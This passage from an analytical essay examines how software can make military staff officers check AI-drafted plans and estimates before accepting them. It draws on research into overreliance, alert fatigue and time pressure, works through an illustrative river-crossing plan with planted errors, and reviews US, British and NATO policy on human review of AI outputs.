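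The experiment is more useful as evidence about writing. Some people kept their own correct answer and added the model's wrong one. In one reply, a person told a colleague to use the corporate credit card for a private hotel booking, then to book with a personal card. Another person wrote that they did not have the information, then replaced this with an answer based on the wrong suggestion. The equivalent in a staff estimate would be a paragraph that gives the engineers' limit of 30 tons but keeps the draft's sentence giving it as 60. Software should therefore check the text again after the officer edits it.

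Highlighting failed because the software looked for text that resembled the suggestion rather than text that answered the question. One user complained that the coloured sentences almost never contained the answer. If a draft gives the bridge's capacity as 60 tons, this method will highlight the line in the March survey with the same figure, and the officer will see apparent confirmation.

Highlighting contradictions is more promising because it doesn't assume the draft is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* recommends this but doesn't test it.

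### Arguing the opposite

Less direct evidence exists about making users argue against a draft. Ghosh and colleagues cite the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as proof that considering why advice might be wrong reduces overreliance, but none of the designs in that experiment asked people to consider this. In most of the relevant work, a model supplies the objection instead.

*Who Does What?* describes an experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate in group decisions. The model could improve accuracy when it challenged an AI's recommendation, but had little effect when it challenged the majority of the group. People tended to treat the model as a person, which may have made them feel challenged and less willing to discuss its points. This suggests that a staff should have the devil's advocate challenge the machine's draft before officers have defended it to each other.

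A model can also argue either side from the same evidence. In a test in *Who Does What?*, researchers gave GPT-4o 100 radiology reports and asked it to explain both a positive and a negative diagnosis for each. In one case it cited the same small artery defect both as a sign of a blood clot and as too slight to support diagnosing one. Sometimes it pointed out a flaw in the diagnosis it was asked to support, but the researchers conclude that models may not be good at resisting an incorrect diagnosis.

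A well-written argument for or against the draft is weak evidence of whether the draft is right. Asking the officer for an objection avoids adding more fluent text to the screen. The officer should also have to name a report that supports the objection.

### Four errors in one course of action

Suppose a decision aid drafts this plan for the brigade:

> **Course of action: cross at dusk**
>
> 1. The enemy battalion has left the northern crossing. The engineers move to the river at 1800 and start building a bridge.
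> 2. The new bridge takes six hours to build.
> 3. The tanks cross at 2200 and take the far bank.
> 4. Full fuel trucks follow before dawn on the supply road, where the existing bridge carries 60 tons.

The plan contains four planted errors. No report shows that the last ten enemy vehicles have left. A bridge started at 1800 won't be ready until midnight, two hours after the tanks are due to cross. The load limit comes from the March survey, but the engineers' September survey gives 30 tons, and a full fuel truck weighs 35. Nobody searches the far bank for mines.

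The table shows what each prompt should expose. These are predictions from the wording, not results from a trial.

| Prompt before the officer can accept | Should expose | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| "What does step 1 assume about the enemy, and which report supports it?" | The ten vehicles | The timing, the load limit and the mines |
| "What is the date of the latest survey of the bridge in step 4?" | The load limit, if the officer checks with the engineers | The vehicles, the timing and the mines |
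| "What happens if the fuel trucks can't cross?" | None directly, though it shows that the load limit matters | All four, if the officer answers without checking |
| "What is the best reason to wait until morning, and which report supports it?" | The ten vehicles, and perhaps the mines | The timing and the load limit |
| "What must happen before the first tank reaches the far bank?" | The mines, if the officer has planned a crossing before, and perhaps the timing | The vehicles and the load limit |
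| Highlighting of times that conflict | The timing | The vehicles, the load limit and the mines |

An officer can answer a what-if question about the consequences of a failure without considering whether the failure is likely. For example, the officer can correctly answer that the tanks would run out of fuel by noon and still believe that the bridge carries 60 tons. This may be one reason what-if questions did poorly in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. The answer becomes useful if the software then prompts the officer for the source of the 60-ton figure.

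An assumptions question can also get a true but useless answer, such as "It assumes the bridge is strong enough." Ghosh and colleagues accepted any answer because they wanted to encourage reflection, but an officer needs to find out whether the assumption holds. The example questions therefore ask for a report or a date. If the officer can't find one, the software should accept "none found" and keep that answer beside the claim when the plan goes to the commander.

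### Who writes the questions

In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the plans, the drafts and the questions about assumptions. For each step, the researchers told it to state the underlying assumption and add one false option. But they had told it what kind of error to put in each flawed plan, and they inspected the plans and drafts by hand. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would ask about an error it had made without being told to make one.

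Questions written by the model may not expose its mistakes. If it has inferred from the drone report that the whole battalion left, it may write questions that take the departure for granted, such as "What does step 1 assume about the eastern road?" The officer can answer this well and accept the plan without thinking about the ten vehicles. Questions about existing steps are also a poor way to find a missing one, such as the search for mines.

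Multiple-choice answers can make this worse. If the model's list leaves out the assumption that matters, an officer who picks the best option may feel they have checked the step properly. Showing a blank box before the list would give the officer a chance to think of something the model missed.

People can write some of the questions in advance. Engineers know that load limits go out of date, so they can require the survey date for every bridge, whether or not the model flags the figure as doubtful. Intelligence officers can require a count of enemy vehicles that nobody has located. But fixed questions cover only errors that somebody expected. A fixed form also doesn't guarantee a good question, since the what-if questions in the experiment came from a template.

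A second model might find less predictable gaps, especially if it has different files. If it has access to the engineers' records, its questions could include why the draft uses the March survey when there is a September one.

Ashktorab and colleagues propose forcing steps only when the AI's confidence isn't high. That would spare officers many needless questions, but it would also skip the question about the bridge, because the model will usually appear confident about its outdated figure. Rules based on the type of claim would be safer. Every load limit a convoy depends on could trigger the question about dates, while the weather description could go through without a question.

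The officer might also paste the question back into the chat window and submit whatever the model writes. Asking for the report itself, or for the name of the engineer who confirmed the limit, makes this harder than asking for a paragraph of reasoning.

A unit can test its questions before making them mandatory. It can mix old drafts in which specialists have found errors with sound ones, and have officers who don't know about the errors answer each question. A question is useful if it leads officers to errors they would otherwise miss without making them reject sound drafts. The unit should drop any question that every officer answers correctly while leaving the error in place.

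## Whether added steps survive the pace of a command post

A question that exposes errors in a trial may stop doing so once an officer has answered it 200 times. In the experiments on forcing steps, participants usually encountered each step in a single session and could not bypass it. Officers in a headquarters use their software for months, often in a hurry, and can rush a step, avoid it or have it switched off.

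### How a step wears out

Suppose the software requires an officer to enter the date of the latest bridge survey before accepting a fuel estimate. In the first week, the logistics officer calls the engineers each time. By the third week, the officer has noticed that any date unlocks the button and types "March" without checking. A colleague pastes in a saved paragraph of suitable reasoning. Another drafts the estimate with a different model that has no such step, then copies the result across. One night the commander needs the estimate at once and orders the requirement switched off, and nobody remembers to switch it back on.

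Hospitals have had similar trouble with software that warns doctors about prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Overriding them was often right, because many didn't matter for the patient concerned, but doctors who get used to dismissing alerts may dismiss an important one just as quickly.

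Alert fatigue seems to depend more on how many alerts people receive and how often they repeat than on how long the alerts have been in use. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians. Each extra reminder during a patient's visit made a clinician about 30% less likely to accept one, and repeated reminders lowered acceptance further. Responses to a newly introduced alert did not fade over time. A decision aid should therefore ask about each survey once and store the answer until the survey or the planned load changes.

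When a step is compulsory, people may record it as done without doing it. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the checklist every time. On average, the surgical teams carried out 4 of the 13 checks, and no team carried out all of them. To find out whether its own step still works, a unit should measure how long officers spend on it, how often they submit identical text and how often an answer leads to a change in the draft.

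In the essay *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, expects the same decay in headquarters, through informal workarounds and "ritualized compliance". Talbert also points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will approve by default. For the bridge, the software could show, beside the question, a link to the survey and a button that messages the engineers, so that checking takes little more effort than typing a made-up date.

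### Judging first against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured the tradeoff between accuracy and time when people must answer before they see advice. In the main experiment, 316 Americans recruited online spent 20 minutes on logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Half worked with two timers on the screen, one of which allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and a second-best or wrong one otherwise.

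| | Advice shown first | Own answer first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without timers** | | | |
| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 79 | 86 |
| Poor advice followed | 41% | 36% | – |
| **With timers** | | | |
| Seconds per puzzle | 41 | 55 | 44 |
| Poor advice followed | 59% | 44% | – |
| Score, with half credit for second-best answers | 74% | 76% | 51% |

Without timers, answering before seeing the advice and answering after gave similar results. With timers, answering first reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points but took a third longer, and scores per puzzle did not differ significantly. At these speeds, a person would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes when shown the advice first and 22 when answering first, for total scores of about 22 and 17 points. Answering first is therefore a poor choice for a long queue of small decisions, but a better one when following one piece of bad advice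 could lose a convoy.

The benefit also depended on the person. Swaroop and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of people working with timers. On hard puzzles, the half who followed poor advice most often scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half were slower when they answered first and not significantly more accurate. People's behavior in the first ten minutes predicted their behavior in the next ten, while personality questionnaires predicted very little. A unit could use exercises with planted errors to find the officers who need the step, though officers may resent being singled out.

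An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under a timer, they kept working fast after it was gone. Officers who learn to rush a step during a busy week may likewise keep rushing it when they have more time.

Time pressure may also make people stick with the first answer they see or give. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which people with more time moved further away from wrong advice shown at the start. In another, people gave their own answer first, and those with more time were more willing to replace it with the AI's. If both results hold in a headquarters, an officer who makes a hurried judgment before seeing the AI's draft is better protected against a bad draft but less likely to accept a good correction.

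Experts can also be misled by an AI's advice when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts worked on half of the images under a time limit. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. These mistakes were larger under time pressure, though no more frequent, because the experts moved further towards the advice. A trial that only counted errors would have missed this effect, and the size of an error also matters in military estimates such as load limits.

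Mastrianni and colleagues report the most encouraging result for an urgent setting. They gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children, with limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Clinicians made more correct decisions when AI gave them both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI, and they took no longer, even though some recommendations were wrong. Results with the summary alone were not significantly different from those with no AI or with both the summary and the recommendation.

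The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, after many clinicians had already formed a view, so it worked partly as a judgment-first design without adding a form to fill in. Explicit steps are less welcome. Mastrianni and colleagues cite ophthalmologists who disliked software that prompted them to justify certain decisions, because this added to their work. In a real emergency, information also arrives unevenly, so software can't easily detect when the clinician has seen enough for a recommendation to be useful.

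*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used the task closest to staff work. In the study, 393 Americans played city councillors. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with the water it had polluted. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

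With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those with early access scored 3.80 on average, compared with 2.75 for those with no chatbot, on a scale that counted valid arguments, references and judgments of sources, minus errors. With 30 minutes, people who began alone tended to do better. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Participants' ratings of their own thinking barely differed between groups, so a staff can't rely on officers to notice whether they work better starting with the chatbot or without it.

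In pilot runs without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes. This suggests that staffs should work on a task themselves first when they have time to do it unaided, and start from the draft when they don't. This rule still needs testing with officers. Zhi and colleagues planted no errors in the chatbot's answers, so the rule applies to the quality of people's reasoning, not to whether they accept errors.

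### An assistant that competed for attention

Added steps take time, and an officer reading a screen is also not watching the battle. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built from three OpenAI models and connected to a military simulation. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, directed a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units to protect a site. In each 10-minute session they faced either 5 threats, one after another, or 14 that could overlap. Everyone did both versions with and without the assistant, which suggested the next step and answered typed questions.

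People typed only about four yes-or-no replies and one real question to it per session, but they spent about a fifth of their time looking at its text. They spent correspondingly less time watching the simulation.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated, low demand | 100% | 96% |
| Threats investigated, high demand | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved, high demand | 42.1% | 41.4% |

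At high demand, people with the assistant investigated about two fewer of the 14 threats, a significant difference. The paper's conclusion that performance was "comparable across conditions" is true of threats resolved but not of threats investigated. Trust in the assistant also fell from 70 to 52.5 on a 100-point scale when demand rose.

Price and colleagues found that the advice alone was enough to make people miss threats, which they partly blame on dense text, an unrefined interface and participants having to learn everything at once. All ten participants were civilians, so the study is weak evidence of how trained officers would cope. It also didn't test a forcing step, but such a step would appear on the same crowded screen and compete for the same attention.

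The model that wrote the overall plan needed about two minutes. Software could prompt the officer for their own judgment during such a wait, which would delay the decision very little. The officer would still lose two minutes of watching the battle, so this design suits planning better than fighting.

### What 40 seconds costs

Suppose a brigade's decision aid produces 200 summaries, estimates and messages in a 12-hour shift, and a forcing question takes 40 seconds to answer. Answering one for every product would take 2 hours 13 minutes, almost a fifth of one officer's shift, while answering one for only the 30 most consequential products would take 20 minutes.

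The table is also based on the assumptions that a fifth of the products are wrong, as in the earlier worked example, and that the question leads officers to find half of the errors in the products it covers.

| Products that trigger the question | Time | Wrong products among them | Errors caught | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 2 h 13 min | 40 | 20 | 6 min 40 s |
| The 30 most consequential, wrong as often as the rest | 20 min | 6 | 3 | 6 min 40 s |
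| 30 that a good warning signal picks out, 40% of them wrong | 20 min | 12 | 6 | 3 min 20 s |

Choosing products by consequence directs the available time to the errors that would do most harm and lets the other 37 through, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to find each error. The first row is also optimistic, because officers are unlikely to answer the 200th question as carefully as the first. If officers who are asked the question every time catch only a fifth of the errors, they find 8 and spend nearly 17 minutes on each.

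Following up a doubt takes longer than answering the question. If one question in five leads to a ten-minute call to the engineers, 200 questions lead to 40 calls, which add 6 hours 40 minutes. Limiting the questions to the 30 most consequential products reduces the time spent on calls to an hour. If a unit allows time only for the 40 seconds of answering, its officers will soon stop making the calls.

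### What should trigger the question

A selective step needs a rule for when to appear, and every rule lets some errors through.

| Trigger | When the question appears | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The product could affect lives or commit forces to a move they can't reverse | Errors in products that look routine, such as a fuel annex |
| Low confidence | The model's score falls below a set level | Errors the model makes confidently, such as a limit copied from an old survey |
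| Model conflict | Two models give different answers | Errors both models make, for example because both read the March survey |
| Random sampling | The software picks products by lot | Most errors, since 30 picks from 200 miss 85% of them on average |

Stakes are the best basis for a default rule, because an officer can judge them without knowing whether the draft is right. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer over their decisions, yet tended to defer more to wrong advice. A banner reading "critical decision" might therefore slow officers down without making them examine the draft more closely, so the question they are asked has to name something to check.

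*Top US Intelligence Officials Are Facing Tough Questions About the Iran War* (2026) reports that an American missile struck an Iranian primary school and killed more than 165 people, probably because the targeting intelligence was out of date. A rule that requires an extra check when the stakes are high would cover every strike, but asking "Are you sure?" would probably not have helped here. Asking "When did somebody last confirm what this building is used for?" might have. A confidence score could stay high if the old records agreed with each other, and two models given those records would not conflict.

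Random sampling catches few errors, but it shows how often the other selection rules miss them. Suppose a unit reserves 5 of its 30 questions per shift for products picked at random from those no other rule selected, and specialists check these products later. Two shifts a day for a week give 70 checked products. If 7 are wrong, the error rate among products the other rules passed over is about 10%, and plausibly between 5% and 19%. A commander can judge from that whether the rules overlook a serious number of errors. Random selection also keeps officers from predicting which routine product will bring a question.

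None of these triggers reveals an option that the software left out. Talbert warns that if an AI presents one "best" target and filters out the rest, a pause before approval only delays the approval. For the pause to help, the software would have to show the alternatives first.

### The pressure to go faster

US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. The US military has said that AI tools help it "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", as Common Dreams reported. A 40-second question for each target struck would have taken less than four hours of work a day across the whole force, though the total would be higher because analysts also review targets that nobody strikes. The force could handle that work, but the delay is a problem because it comes at the end of the process, when an aircraft may be short of fuel or the target about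 to move.

Critics argue that the pace already leaves too little time for checking. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene. They probably spoke at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which listed witnesses from groups including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Their concern is plausible, but measuring it would require data on how often reviewers approve wrong targets at different speeds.

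Staff doing office work are under pressure to use the tools more. *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can’* (Hale, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, encouraged staff to use GenAI.mil. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a dedicated task force that is working to speed up adoption in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. By contrast, the office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

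These incentives work against forcing steps even if nobody opposes those steps. A headquarters can count its users and the hours it saved more easily than the convoys it avoided losing because an officer made a phone call.

### When a late decision does more harm

Commanders have good reasons to want speed, and an imperfect order given early can be better than a correct one given hours later. A brigade that waits for a patrol to search the western woods may find that the enemy has reoccupied the crossing. US Army planners are taught to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to subordinate units, so a brigade staff that overruns also takes time its battalions need for rehearsals and reconnaissance.

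A step is worth its delay if the chance that it prevents a decisive error, multiplied by the harm of that error, exceeds the harm of the delay. If a step prevents one such error in 40 uses, the error must do more than 40 times as much harm as the delay. In planning for the next day, a 40-second delay does almost no harm, so the step easily meets this test. When a missile is 30 seconds away, the same delay could result in the loss of the ship, so no on-screen question is worth adding.

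Talbert makes a similar distinction, accepting machine speed against missiles and drone swarms but wanting friction in deliberate strikes, where questions of law and escalation matter most. The hard cases fall between these, such as a moving target that will be out of reach in ten minutes. For those, staff have to do the checking earlier. They can confirm the sources for likely targets, routes and no-strike sites before the shift begins, and the software can then interrupt only when something has changed since that check. A planning staff usually has hours, so it can follow the fuller steps, including writing down a judgment before the draft appears.

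### What policy protects

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive does not extend to software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It would therefore not stop a commander from removing a question from a drafting tool.

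British and NATO policies are broader but less specific. The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (2024) directs defence teams to apply principles such as human-centricity and understanding to their AI projects. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction". A designer could cite either to support a forcing step, but these principles do not require a first judgment, a pause or a question before the user accepts an output.

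Legislation may change this. A lawmaker quoted in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* said Congress had not set a clear statutory framework for AI in lethal operations. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to add safeguards to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. On its own, such a rule could end up like the surgical checklist, with operators ticking a box for every target without reviewing it carefully.

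A purchasing rule would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. It could require a supplier to show, in a trial with planted errors and realistic time limits, that officers using the software catch more of the errors without rejecting many more sound drafts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 already provides for a team to develop a standard assessment for AI models, which could include such a trial.

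A unit can already specify in its standing orders who may switch a step off and for how long. The software can record the reason and turn the step back on at the next change of shift.
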